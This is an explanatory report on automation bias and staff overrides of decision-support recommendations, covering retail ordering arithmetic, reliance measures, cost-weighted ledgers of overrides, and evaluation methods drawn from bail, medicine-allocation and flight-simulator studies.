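# Automation Bias and Override Design in Operational Decision-Support Systems

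## What operational decision-support systems recommend and how staff misuse them

An operational decision-support system is software that recommends a routine business decision and lets a person accept or change the recommendation. Supermarkets use such systems to order stock, warehouses and call centres use them to draw up rosters, and fashion chains use them to decide when to cut a price and by how much. Each decision is small, but there are a great many of them. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010), a study of how supermarket managers treat automated order advice, covered 19,417 combinations of item and store across just five stores, or nearly 4,000 items per store.

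Staff override a recommendation when they change or reject it, and the override rate is the share of recommendations they override. Adherence is the share they carry out unchanged or, where the decision is a quantity, how close the final figure comes to the recommended one. Oracle's *Store Orders*, the documentation for a retail ordering application, describes a common arrangement. A retailer puts milk and eggs on semi-automatic replenishment, and the central system generates an order. Staff can enter their own quantities on a mobile device, but the replenishment system still determines what ships.

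Staff misuse these systems by accepting wrong recommendations or changing sound ones. Knowing what goes into a recommendation helps explain both errors.

### How a replenishment system arrives at an order

For each item in a store, the system uses past sales to forecast demand until the next order could arrive. If the forecast is 42 units, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical forecast error) of 6, stocking exactly 42 would leave the store short about half the time, so the system adds some safety stock.

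How much to add depends on what a lost sale costs compared with a leftover unit. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use the standard yardstick, the critical fractile:

ρ = p / (p + h)

Here p is the profit on a unit sold and h is the cost of holding an unsold unit for one period. If p is five times h, then ρ is 5/6, and the store should hold enough to cover demand about five times in six. If demand follows a bell curve, that means stocking 0.97 standard deviations above the forecast. With a forecast of 42 units and a standard deviation of 6, the target stock level is 42 + 0.97 × 6, or about 48 units.

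The rest is subtraction. The store has 15 units on hand and another 12 on order, which count because they are already on their way:

48 − 15 − 12 = 21

The store needs 21 more units. The supplier ships in cases of 12, so the system rounds up to two cases and recommends ordering 24.

Staff scheduling has the same form. The system forecasts the number of customers or parcels for each half-hour and recommends who works when. The objective is the cheapest roster that covers the forecast, and the constraints are contracts, rest periods and skills. A markdown pricing system forecasts how many units will sell at each possible price before the season ends and recommends a new price. The objective is revenue from the remaining stock, subject to constraints such as permitted price points and a minimum margin.

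### What is missing from the calculation

Any number in that subtraction can be wrong without the screen showing it. Suppose the shelf was miscounted and holds 3 units, not 15. The store then needs 48 − 3 − 12 = 33 units, so the right order is three cases, not two. Or suppose the count is right but the shipment of 12 has been lost. The system still subtracts those 12 units, and the right order is again three cases. Baek and colleagues included lost shipments in their simulated inventory problems because a simple ordering formula cannot detect them. The forecast can also miss things, such as a street festival on Saturday that appears in no sales history. Similarly, a roster can be wrong because someone on it called in sick that morning.

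A store manager may know any of these things. Private information is relevant information that the staff member has and the system lacks, and it is the main argument for letting staff change recommendations at all.

Information is private to staff only if the system doesn't receive it. Baek and colleagues tested a version in which a large language model read product descriptions and calendar dates, along with the formula's recommendation, before it placed the order. The system could then take into account that swimwear sells in summer, which previously only a human could contribute. Over 1,320 test problems, the combination scored 0.538 on a normalised profit scale, against 0.445 for the formula alone, although language models also sometimes mistook noise for a shift in demand. Managers make a related mistake when they add a case to an order because Christmas is coming, even though the forecast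 already includes Christmas, and so count the same fact twice.

Advice can also fall short because the system's objective leaves out a relevant cost. The supermarket managers whom Van Donselaar and colleagues studied consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The regression results suggest that these changes improved on the automated advice, in part because the system ignored the cost of handling goods inside the store. The managers knew how much work it takes to unpack a delivery on a busy day, even though they could not forecast demand any better than the system. But the researchers also point out that managers may depart from the advice because their own incentives differ from the system's objective, and such overrides may not help the business.

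### The four outcomes

A recommendation can be sound or wrong, and staff can accept it or change it. That gives four outcomes, which the replenishment example can fill in:

| | Staff accept it | Staff change it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is sound** | Correct acceptance: 24 is right and the store orders 24 | Harmful override: 24 is right and the manager cuts it to 12 |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Harmful acceptance: the count is off, the store needs 36, and 24 goes through | Corrective override: the manager looks at the shelf and orders 36 |

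*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out this scheme under slightly different names (correct and wrong adherence, correct and wrong overriding). Other work, such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviors, calls harmful acceptance "over-reliance" and harmful override "under-reliance".

The scheme best fits yes-or-no decisions, which are what Schoeffer and colleagues analyse. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, but a changed order quantity can still be wrong. A manager who suspects that 24 is wrong may change it to 12 when the store needed 36. The suspicion was correct, but the override counts as harmful because it made the error larger.

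Whether a recommendation was sound also depends on whether anyone could have done better with the information the system and the staff had between them at the time. The target of 48 in the example is set so that demand will exceed it about one time in six, because covering every possible week would cost more than it earned. An empty shelf on Friday is therefore weak evidence that Monday's recommendation was wrong.

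A correct acceptance also doesn't show whether the person relied on the system. Someone who would have ordered the recommended 24 anyway looks the same as someone who pressed the button without reading. Some experiments avoid this problem by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice and recording whether they switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes of this design, in which people rightly or wrongly keep their first answer, or rightly or wrongly abandon it. In most shops and warehouses, the recommendation is on the screen from the start, so there is no first answer to compare.

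### Automation bias and related terms

Much of the vocabulary for these errors comes from the study of cockpits and control rooms, and it is older than most of the software. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and the most common cause they named was false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people still doing it. A retailer might say that a manager who rejects good orders is misusing the ordering system, but in these terms the manager is guilty of disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites an early industrial example of disuse in paper mills, where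 some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

In the same decade, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. In her work with pilots, Mosier divided the resulting errors into commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

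A commission error is a harmful acceptance. An omission error is harder to classify, because there may be nothing on the screen to accept. If the stock record shows 60 units of an item but the shelf is empty, the system recommends no order, the item appears on no list, and nobody checks the shelf. One can treat this as staff wrongly accepting a recommendation to order nothing, but a retailer that counts only the recommendations its system issued will miss these errors.

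Automation bias is a tendency rather than an outcome, and not every harmful acceptance of a recommendation comes from it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) insist that contradicting evidence must have been within reach, so a manager who approves a wrong order that nothing in the store could have exposed is unlucky rather than biased. They also separate a weak form, in which people never consult the evidence, from a strong form, in which people are aware of it and follow the system anyway. A shop manager showing the weak form approves an order without checking the shelf, while one showing the strong form sees that the shelf is empty and still approves the order unchanged. An instruction to check might cure the weak form but would do little for the strong one, because the manager has already checked.

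Head offices can show the same bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count the British Post Office scandal as a case. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because those who used its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money than that the software was wrong. The system produced accounts, not recommendations, so the parallel with ordering is loose, but people did set aside substantial contradicting evidence.

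Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Staff can be complacent for months while every recommendation they accept is correct, then miss the first wrong one because they have stopped checking. Researchers long treated complacency separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to each.

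The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the person does, especially after seeing it err. It produces harmful overrides, though many harmful overrides have other causes, like the Christmas case counted twice. Research on algorithm aversion grew quickly after experiments published by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, largely separate from the work on automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that, of the studies they consulted that explain automation bias by too much trust, only one mentions that people can also trust too little.

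### Why the two errors need treating together

That separation is a practical problem, because the same action by management can lower one error and raise the other. The arithmetic in Schoeffer and colleagues' framework shows why. Count each outcome as a share of all recommendations. Left alone, the system would be right in the cases that end as correct acceptances or harmful overrides, since those are the sound recommendations. With staff involved, the final decision is right in the cases of correct acceptance and corrective override. Subtract one from the other and correct acceptances drop out:

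change in accuracy due to staff = corrective overrides − harmful overrides

Staff improve on a system only if they correct its mistakes more often than they override its correct recommendations, and the override rate does not show which they do more often. Schoeffer and colleagues use the example of ten decisions in which the system is right seven times. Staff get seven decisions right if they accept every recommendation and three if they override every one. If they override exactly three, they get all ten right if those three were the system's mistakes, but only four if all three were correct recommendations.

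Managers want staff to get better at telling sound recommendations from wrong ones, but many measures instead make staff more likely to accept, or to override, recommendations in general. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found such a shift in a pricing task. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, none of them dealers, to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. An AI system gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, which ought to have helped them spot doubtful cases.

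With the richer display, people agreed with the system more often, whether or not it was right. They accepted 74.7% of correct recommendations, up from 69.8%, and overrode and corrected 35.8% of wrong ones, down from 41.9%. Overall accuracy still rose by 2.2 percentage points because the advice was usually right, but this gain was not statistically significant.

That gain could become a loss with a less accurate system. Per hundred recommendations, the display prevented about 3.7 harmful overrides and added about 1.5 harmful acceptances. If the system had been right in fewer than about 55% of cases, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy. Even with a system that was right 75% of the time, the business would be worse off if a harmful acceptance cost more than about two and a half times as much as a harmful override.

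This trade-off is common but not inevitable. In the same experiment, adding a written explanation to the advice raised acceptance of correct advice by a similar amount, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while corrective overrides fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues still warn against concluding that the explanations taught anyone to spot errors. Across all four displays, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Participants got no more than 67% of the prices right with any display, whereas accepting all the advice would have given them 75%.

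## Measuring whether staff overrides improve results

Mishra and colleagues knew the right answer for all 16 cars, so they could count the overrides that helped. A retailer knows its override rate but rarely knows what the right order was, even afterwards. Managers may read a high rate as a sign of stubborn staff or of a poor system.

How often staff override a system does not show whether their overrides improve results. The clearest evidence comes from courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Some judges did much better than others, but their performance had no statistically significant relationship with how often they overrode the algorithm.

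A very low override rate is not a success either, because if staff never override the system, the results are the same as it would have produced alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 management studies, makes this point about a field experiment on loan applications, in which people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. This was possible only because the evaluators sometimes disagreed with the algorithm.

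### What to log

To find out whether overrides help, a business needs a record of every recommendation, including those that staff accepted.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 24 units | Working out what would have happened without the override |
| Final decision | 36 units | The size and direction of the change |
| Who | Store 14, evening manager | Comparing people and stores |
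| When | Monday, 16:10 | Checking what anyone could have known at that moment |
| Reason | Stock count wrong | Separating private information from habit |
| Outcome | 41 sold, 22 left, never sold out | Putting a value on the decision |

The original recommendation is the easiest field to lose because some software overwrites it with the final figure. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, evaluated a system that recommends how to distribute free medicines among clinics in Sierra Leone. To learn how closely local pharmacists had followed its recommendations, they had to collect the pharmacists' allocation documents by hand and check them against warehouse invoices.

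The outcome field should record both how much of the item sold and whether it sold out. Otherwise, low sales in a week could mean either low demand or an empty shelf.

### Pricing the overrides

Suppose a chain logs 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are sound and 100 are wrong. Staff override 200 of them. Assume for simplicity that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, that each corrective override saves 60 euros, and that each harmful one costs 10 euros.

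| | Staff accept | Staff change | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 sound recommendations | 740 | 160 | 160 × −10 = −1,600 euros |
| 100 wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 40 × 60 = +2,400 euros |
| Total | 800 | 200 | +800 euros |

Overrides reduce the share of correct decisions from 90% to 78% (740 + 40 = 780 of every thousand). A manager who looked only at accuracy would stop staff from overriding, and the chain would lose 800 euros for every thousand recommendations.

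Overrides can pay while lowering accuracy because the two errors cost different amounts. Let q be the chance that a given override is corrective. On average it earns 60 euros with probability q and loses 10 with probability 1 − q, so it pays when

60q − 10(1 − q) > 0, which means q > 10/70, or about 14%

Overrides produce a net gain when q, the share that are corrective, exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the loss a corrective override prevents and C is the loss a harmful one causes. In the example, 40 of 200 overrides (20%) were corrective, which is above the break-even threshold of about 14%. At that threshold, six out of seven overrides are mistakes. Staff who apply the rule sensibly will therefore be wrong most of the time when they override, and a report that lists only their mistakes will make them look incompetent.

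The net gain depends heavily on the two prices. If a corrective override saved less than 40 euros, the same 200 overrides would lose money. The calculation should also include staff time, which at 2 euros per override halves the gain to 400 euros and raises the break-even chance to 12/70, or about 17%.

If staff had overridden 200 recommendations at random, about 20 would have been wrong and 180 sound, and the overrides would have lost 600 euros. Staff did better than this, so they can tell good recommendations from bad to some extent. But they also let 60 wrong recommendations through, each worth 60 euros to correct. Someone who made no mistakes would have earned 6,000 euros.

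Splitting the ledger by person risks mistaking bad luck for poor judgment. Suppose ten equally skilled managers make 20 overrides each, and each override has a 20% chance of being corrective. A manager needs at least three corrective overrides to save the company money overall. By luck alone, about one in five managers will have two or fewer and will appear to be costing the company money.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

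Laboratory researchers study the same question by measuring "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Thirteen reported over-reliance (harmful acceptance) and eight reported under-reliance (harmful override). Both rates can be calculated from the ledger. Staff accepted 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 160 of 900 sound ones, an under-reliance rate of 18%.

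Some of the experiments used two measures that also account for the person's answer before seeing the advice. Among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept that answer. Cases where the person and the system were both right or both wrong at the start count towards neither measure.

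A chain could get these figures by asking staff to write down their own order for a small sample of items before the recommendation appears, but this would yield few useful cases. If the system is right nine times in ten, 100 orders would include only about ten wrong recommendations, and staff will have started with the right answer in only some of those. For order quantities, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the recommendation as a fraction of the gap between it and their initial figure. A manager who had 30 in mind, saw 24 and ordered 27 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Like the override rate, this measures the recommendation's influence but not whether that influence improved the order.

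None of these measures includes money, so they cannot replace the ledger, but they help explain it. A fall in both over-reliance and under-reliance suggests that staff are judging the system's advice better, not just accepting it more readily. The norms from the experiments probably don't carry over to shops, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

### Forecast value added

Many planners change the forecast behind an order and leave the order itself to the system. The usual test of such changes is forecast value added, which compares the size of the error before and after the human change:

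forecast value added = error of the system's forecast − error of the changed forecast

A positive figure means the person brought the forecast closer to what happened. In the earlier replenishment example, the system forecasts demand of 42 units. If a manager raises the forecast to 45 and demand turns out to be 47, the error falls from 5 units to 2, so the forecast value added is 3 units. Averaging this figure over many items and weeks is easy and shows which planners' changes improve forecasts.

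But the manager's override in this example did not change the store's order. The store needed 21 more units with a forecast of 42 and 24 more with a forecast of 45, and because the supplier ships in cases of 12, it would order two cases either way.

A more accurate forecast can lower profit. Suppose a florist earns 5 euros on each bunch sold, loses 1 euro on each bunch thrown away, and stocks exactly what the forecast predicts. The system forecasts 45, the manager cuts this to 37, and 40 customers come. The manager's forecast was closer, with an error of 3 against 5. But stocking 45 would have left five unsold bunches and cost the florist 5 euros, while stocking 37 meant turning away three customers and missing out on 15 euros of profit. Forecast error counts a unit too many and a unit too few as equally bad, but very few businesses lose the same amount from each.

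The designers of the Sierra Leone system trained it to give more weight to clinics that were likely to run short, where a forecast error would leave patients without medicine. On past data that the model had not seen, this left 5% less demand unmet than the same method without the weighting. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites a field experiment at an American car-parts chain, in which profit was the deciding measure, as evidence that forecast accuracy alone is not enough.

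Forecast value added also overstates the benefit of cutting a forecast if the company uses sales to measure demand. The florist had 40 customers, but the till recorded only 37 sales. Measured against sales, the manager's forecast was exactly right and the system's was 8 too high.

### The outcome nobody sees

Every method so far depends on knowing what would have happened without the override, and the override often makes that impossible to observe. If a manager rejects a markdown on coats, the company never learns how many would have sold at the lower price. If a supervisor adds two people to a roster, nobody sees how long the queue would have been without them.

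How hard it is to evaluate an override of a stock order depends on whether the manager raised or cut the order. If a manager raises an order and some units are left over, the company has seen the full demand and can work out what the smaller order would have sold. If a manager cuts an order and the stock runs out, the sales record doesn't include the unmet demand, so the company can't work out what the larger order would have sold.

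In the replenishment example, the store had 15 units on hand and 12 on the way, so the recommended order of 24 would have given it 51 to sell. The manager ordered 12 instead, and the store sold all 39 units it then had. The log entry would be the same whether demand was exactly 39 or higher. Assume a lost sale costs 5 euros and a leftover unit costs 1 euro. The smaller order then saved 12 euros if demand was exactly 39, because it avoided 12 leftover units, but lost 60 euros if demand was 51 or more, because the store missed 12 sales.

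Chung and colleagues faced this problem in Sierra Leone, where clinics record the medicine they hand out but not the patients they turn away. Their solution rests on an identity:

demand = consumption + unmet demand

How the government allocates medicine does not change how many patients need it, so any increase in total consumption reduces unmet demand by the same amount. The researchers could therefore use consumption records to measure changes in unmet demand. This reasoning fails if clinics hand out medicine that nobody needs, so the researchers checked whether clinics gave out more when they had plenty or rationed when they ran low. They found no significant evidence of either.

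The identity applies only partly to a shop. In Sierra Leone, the total supply was fixed and the question was where to send it. A shop can always sell a little more by ordering far too much, so it must subtract the cost of unsold stock from the gain in sales.

### Why experience may never settle it

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that staff may not learn from experience whether to trust the system. The paper's example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy, but the model also fits a shop where software flags probable errors in stock records and an employee decides whether to count the shelf.

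The employee has a hunch about each item and a belief, expressed as a probability, that the software is a better judge than they are. They count only what the software flags when this probability is high, and follow their hunches when it is low. In between, they count either when both the software and their hunch point to an error or when at least one does, depending on how likely an error must be to justify walking to the shelf. After each count, they update their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They learn the truth only about the shelves they count and don't update their belief based on the others, which the paper calls verification bias.

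Suppose a better system flags 90% of wrong records and 10% of sound ones, a worse system flags 70% and 30%, and the accuracy of the employee's own hunches falls between the two. In the model, each flag that proves correct then adds 0.25 to the log odds that the system is the better kind, and each false alarm subtracts 1.10.

Suppose the system is the better kind and 100 of 1,000 records are wrong. It flags 90 of those, along with 90 of the 900 sound records. An employee who counts only flagged shelves sees 90 confirmed flags, worth about +23, and 90 false alarms, worth about −99, so they lose confidence in the system even though it is the better kind. Counting the shelves for the 810 sound records it correctly left alone would have added about +204.

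As confidence falls, the employee goes back to following hunches and starts counting some shelves that the software did not flag. Many of those turn out to be fine, so confidence recovers and the cycle begins again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if the problem is rare enough, which with the numbers above means that fewer than about 33% of records are wrong.

The opposite failure can occur when problems are common. If 800 of 1,000 records are wrong, even the worse system produces 560 confirmed flags and only 60 false alarms, and nobody discovers its 240 misses because nobody counts those shelves. When more than about 65% of records are wrong, the employee may come to believe permanently that the worse system is better than they are.

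This result is a theorem, not an observation of real staff, who do not update their beliefs by formula. Still, it weakens the common inference that people who keep overriding a good system are averse to algorithms. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that such people may never learn from their work that the system is better. In the example, counting a few randomly chosen unflagged shelves each week would help.

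### Randomly withholding overrides

The most direct way to measure whether overrides improve results is to keep the system's recommendation in a random share of the cases where staff wanted to change it.

1. Staff enter their changes and reasons as usual.
2. For each override, the software makes a random draw that decides whether the change or the original recommendation goes through.
3. The log keeps both figures and the result of the draw.
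4. After enough cases, an analyst compares the average profit where the override went through with the average where it did not.

Because the two groups are assigned at random, the difference in profit between them measures the average value of an override. Staff choose which recommendations to override, so comparing overridden orders with accepted ones would mix the value of overriding with the difficulty of the cases.

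The average override in the ledger earns 4 euros. If profit per order typically varies by about 30 euros, a test that withholds half the overrides needs nearly 900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. At 200 overrides a week, this takes about nine weeks and costs the chain roughly 3,500 euros in lost profit if the gain is real. Withholding one override in ten takes about 25 weeks but reduces that cost to roughly 2,000 euros.

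Some overrides should never enter the draw, such as those concerning a product recall or a roster that breaks the law on rest periods. Staff should know about the test, although they may then put less effort into overrides that might not count. When stores share a limited supply, sending an extra case to one store leaves less for the others, so the draw should be made by region rather than by order. Two field experiments in car-parts retailing have used random assignment to measure how staff overrides affect profit. A random draw requires a company to enforce the system's recommendations in only a fraction of cases, although Amazon argues that a company cannot measure a system's accuracy unless it enforces them.

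### Replaying recommendations

A cheaper method is to simulate a past period. The analyst uses the demand from that period and the orders the system recommended to calculate what the store would have sold and what it would have had left. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the orders staff actually placed and compares the results.

The replay must carry stock over from one day to the next. If Monday's recommended order would have left ten more units on the shelf, the system would have recommended a smaller order on Thursday, so the analyst must recalculate Thursday's recommendation rather than copy it from the log.

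Replay works best when the person's decision doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study of investors who receive automated advice to rebalance their portfolios. An ordinary investor who ignores the advice doesn't affect market prices, so researchers can calculate what the recommended portfolio would have earned. In that study, leaving the final decision to the investor cost very little.

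Replays are harder for shops because they need to include demand that went unrecorded when shelves were empty. The Sierra Leone researchers tested their method on past data before anyone used it, and it left 98% less demand unmet than the government's existing spreadsheet tool. But they had to treat past consumption as total demand, which leaves out patients whom clinics had turned away. A replay like this is useful for rejecting poor methods early, but it is weak evidence of how much a system will achieve in use.

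### Instrumental variables

Sometimes a company cannot force staff to follow a recommendation but can influence how likely they are to follow it. Comparing staff who follow the system with those who do not would be misleading, because well-run stores may both follow it more and sell more. The company can avoid this problem by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how closely staff follow the system and affects the outcome only through that change. The safest instrument is a random draw.

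In May 2023 Sierra Leone's government introduced the medicine-allocation system in five of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random, and officials could still override it. To measure adherence, Chung and colleagues calculated the difference between the actual and recommended quantities for each clinic and product, put the differences on a common scale and averaged them by district. The average difference ranged from zero in one district to 0.11 in the least compliant, so adherence ranged from 0.89 to 1.

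The analysis then has three steps:

1. Estimate how much selection for the programme raised adherence. It went up by 0.89, where 1 would mean a move from no adherence to complete adherence.
2. Estimate how much selection raised consumption.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. The result is the effect of following the recommendations, among those who followed because their district was selected.

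The researchers report a 37% increase in consumption from this calculation. Their main analysis, which compared the selected districts with a weighted mix of other clinics that had followed similar trends beforehand, gave 19%. Imperfect adherence cannot explain most of the gap, since dividing by 0.89 raises an estimate by only about 13%. On the standardised scale that both analyses use, the two effects are almost identical, at 0.115 and 0.116. The percentages differ mainly because of how the researchers converted the effects to percentages. The 37% is a simple average of percentage gains across products, which gives heavy weight to products with erratic consumption, so the 19% is the safer figure to quote.

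The method also assumes that selection affected consumption only through the recommendations. The researchers argue that patients and clinic staff did not know about the programme and so could not have reacted to it. But the researchers also ran two training sessions for officials and frontline workers. If the training improved the handling of medicine in other ways, the estimate would include that improvement too. The result measures the value of the new system relative to the old procedure, not whether the few changes that local pharmacists made were good ones. The researchers attribute most of the lower adherence to logistical and communication problems.

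A retailer can use the same method to evaluate overrides. Suppose a random half of recommendations requires an extra confirmation before staff can change them. Without this step, staff override 20% of recommendations and earn 0.80 euros per recommendation, as in the ledger. With it, they override 12% and earn 1.04 euros. Removing the step therefore adds 8 overrides per 100 recommendations and loses 24 euros, or 3 euros per additional override. The average override without the step gains 4 euros, but the overrides that the step prevents lose 3 euros on average. This calculation holds only if the extra confirmation affects profit solely by preventing overrides. If it also makes staff think harder about the quantities they enter, the 3-euro figure combines both effects.

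### When the decision hides the result

In some jobs the outcome is visible only for the cases that staff let through. A company that refuses a customer credit never learns whether that customer would have paid. In bail decisions, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed another offence. Angelova and colleagues developed their method for this situation, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020.

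The researchers first set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, because a judge who releases few defendants will see little misconduct even with poor judgment. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Similarly, a planner who always orders generously will have few empty shelves, so a fair comparison with the system would hold total stock constant.

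The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. Repeating this for many risk scores let them estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

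The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, and 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though this figure is much less certain. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed some form of misconduct. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to 14.7%.

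The method's complexity is justified because the researchers could not have reached a useful estimate without the random assignment. They could only have assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, which would have put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. Their 90% estimate was still at least 87% when they extended the lines less far, and it was 91% when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

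The law requires bail judges to weigh only the risk of misconduct, so the study has a single measure of success, whereas most managers have several aims. The method also requires cases to be assigned to staff more or less at random. That may be true of credit applications or returned goods that go to whoever is on shift, but not of store managers, who each run their own shop. A large sample also helps. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were not just lucky, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

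## Finding out where staff accept wrong recommendations

Harmful acceptances are harder to find than overrides, which leave a record that someone disagreed with the system. In the log, a wrong order that a manager approved looks the same as a sound one. Staff accepted 60 of 100 wrong recommendations in the chain's ledger, but a real chain would have to search for those 60. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the wrong recommendations themselves, so they know where each one is.

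### The flight-simulator experiment

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment of this kind in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka explains the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, and they had to respond to 100 events by pressing the correct button. An event occurred whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters warned the first group that the aid could miss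 events or give wrong instructions, and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of these students followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

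The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the group without it. Aided students got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that was wrong on more than about 20% of events, they would have done better without it.

Without the comparison group, the 41% omission figure could simply mean that the events were hard to spot. No such comparison is possible for the commission errors, because the comparison group never received the wrong instructions.

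### Why people accept wrong recommendations

The simplest explanation is that accepting takes less effort. Checking an order may mean a walk to the stockroom, while approving it takes one tap. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a small difference in effort on 2,784 online workers. The workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Half had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.

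The extra effort of having to type a value led workers to mark fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, attitudes to AI and time spent.

Staff tend to choose whichever option takes the least effort, which is not always accepting the recommendation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study of hotel managers who received price recommendations but could leave their prices unchanged with almost no effort. They changed prices too rarely and lost revenue. In an ordering system that sends every recommendation to the supplier unless someone stops it, the same inertia would let wrong orders through.

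People may also trust the system's judgment more than their own. In the flight experiment, students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the 1,230 workers in Beck and colleagues' study who had answered a survey about AI a week before the task, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, and the sceptics were more accurate.

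People can follow wrong recommendations without overestimating the system. The students thought on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so telling staff that a system makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

A third cause is a weaker sense of responsibility. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 people filled in after the flights, so following the aid may have made some of them feel less responsible.

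If sharing a task with a machine weakens responsibility, adding a second person may not restore it. Skitka ran another experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs whose members both had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Having a regional planner countersign store orders may therefore not add a check, since the planner and the store manager may each expect the other to have looked.

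The last cause is divided attention. A store manager approving orders may also be serving customers and dealing with a late delivery. The manager can feel fully responsible and be willing to make the effort, yet miss an error because they are looking at something else.

### Experts, workload and reliability

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combines these causes in an integrated model, in which characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation interact to determine how much attention someone gives to checking. Too little attention can produce both omission and commission errors. The person may never look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

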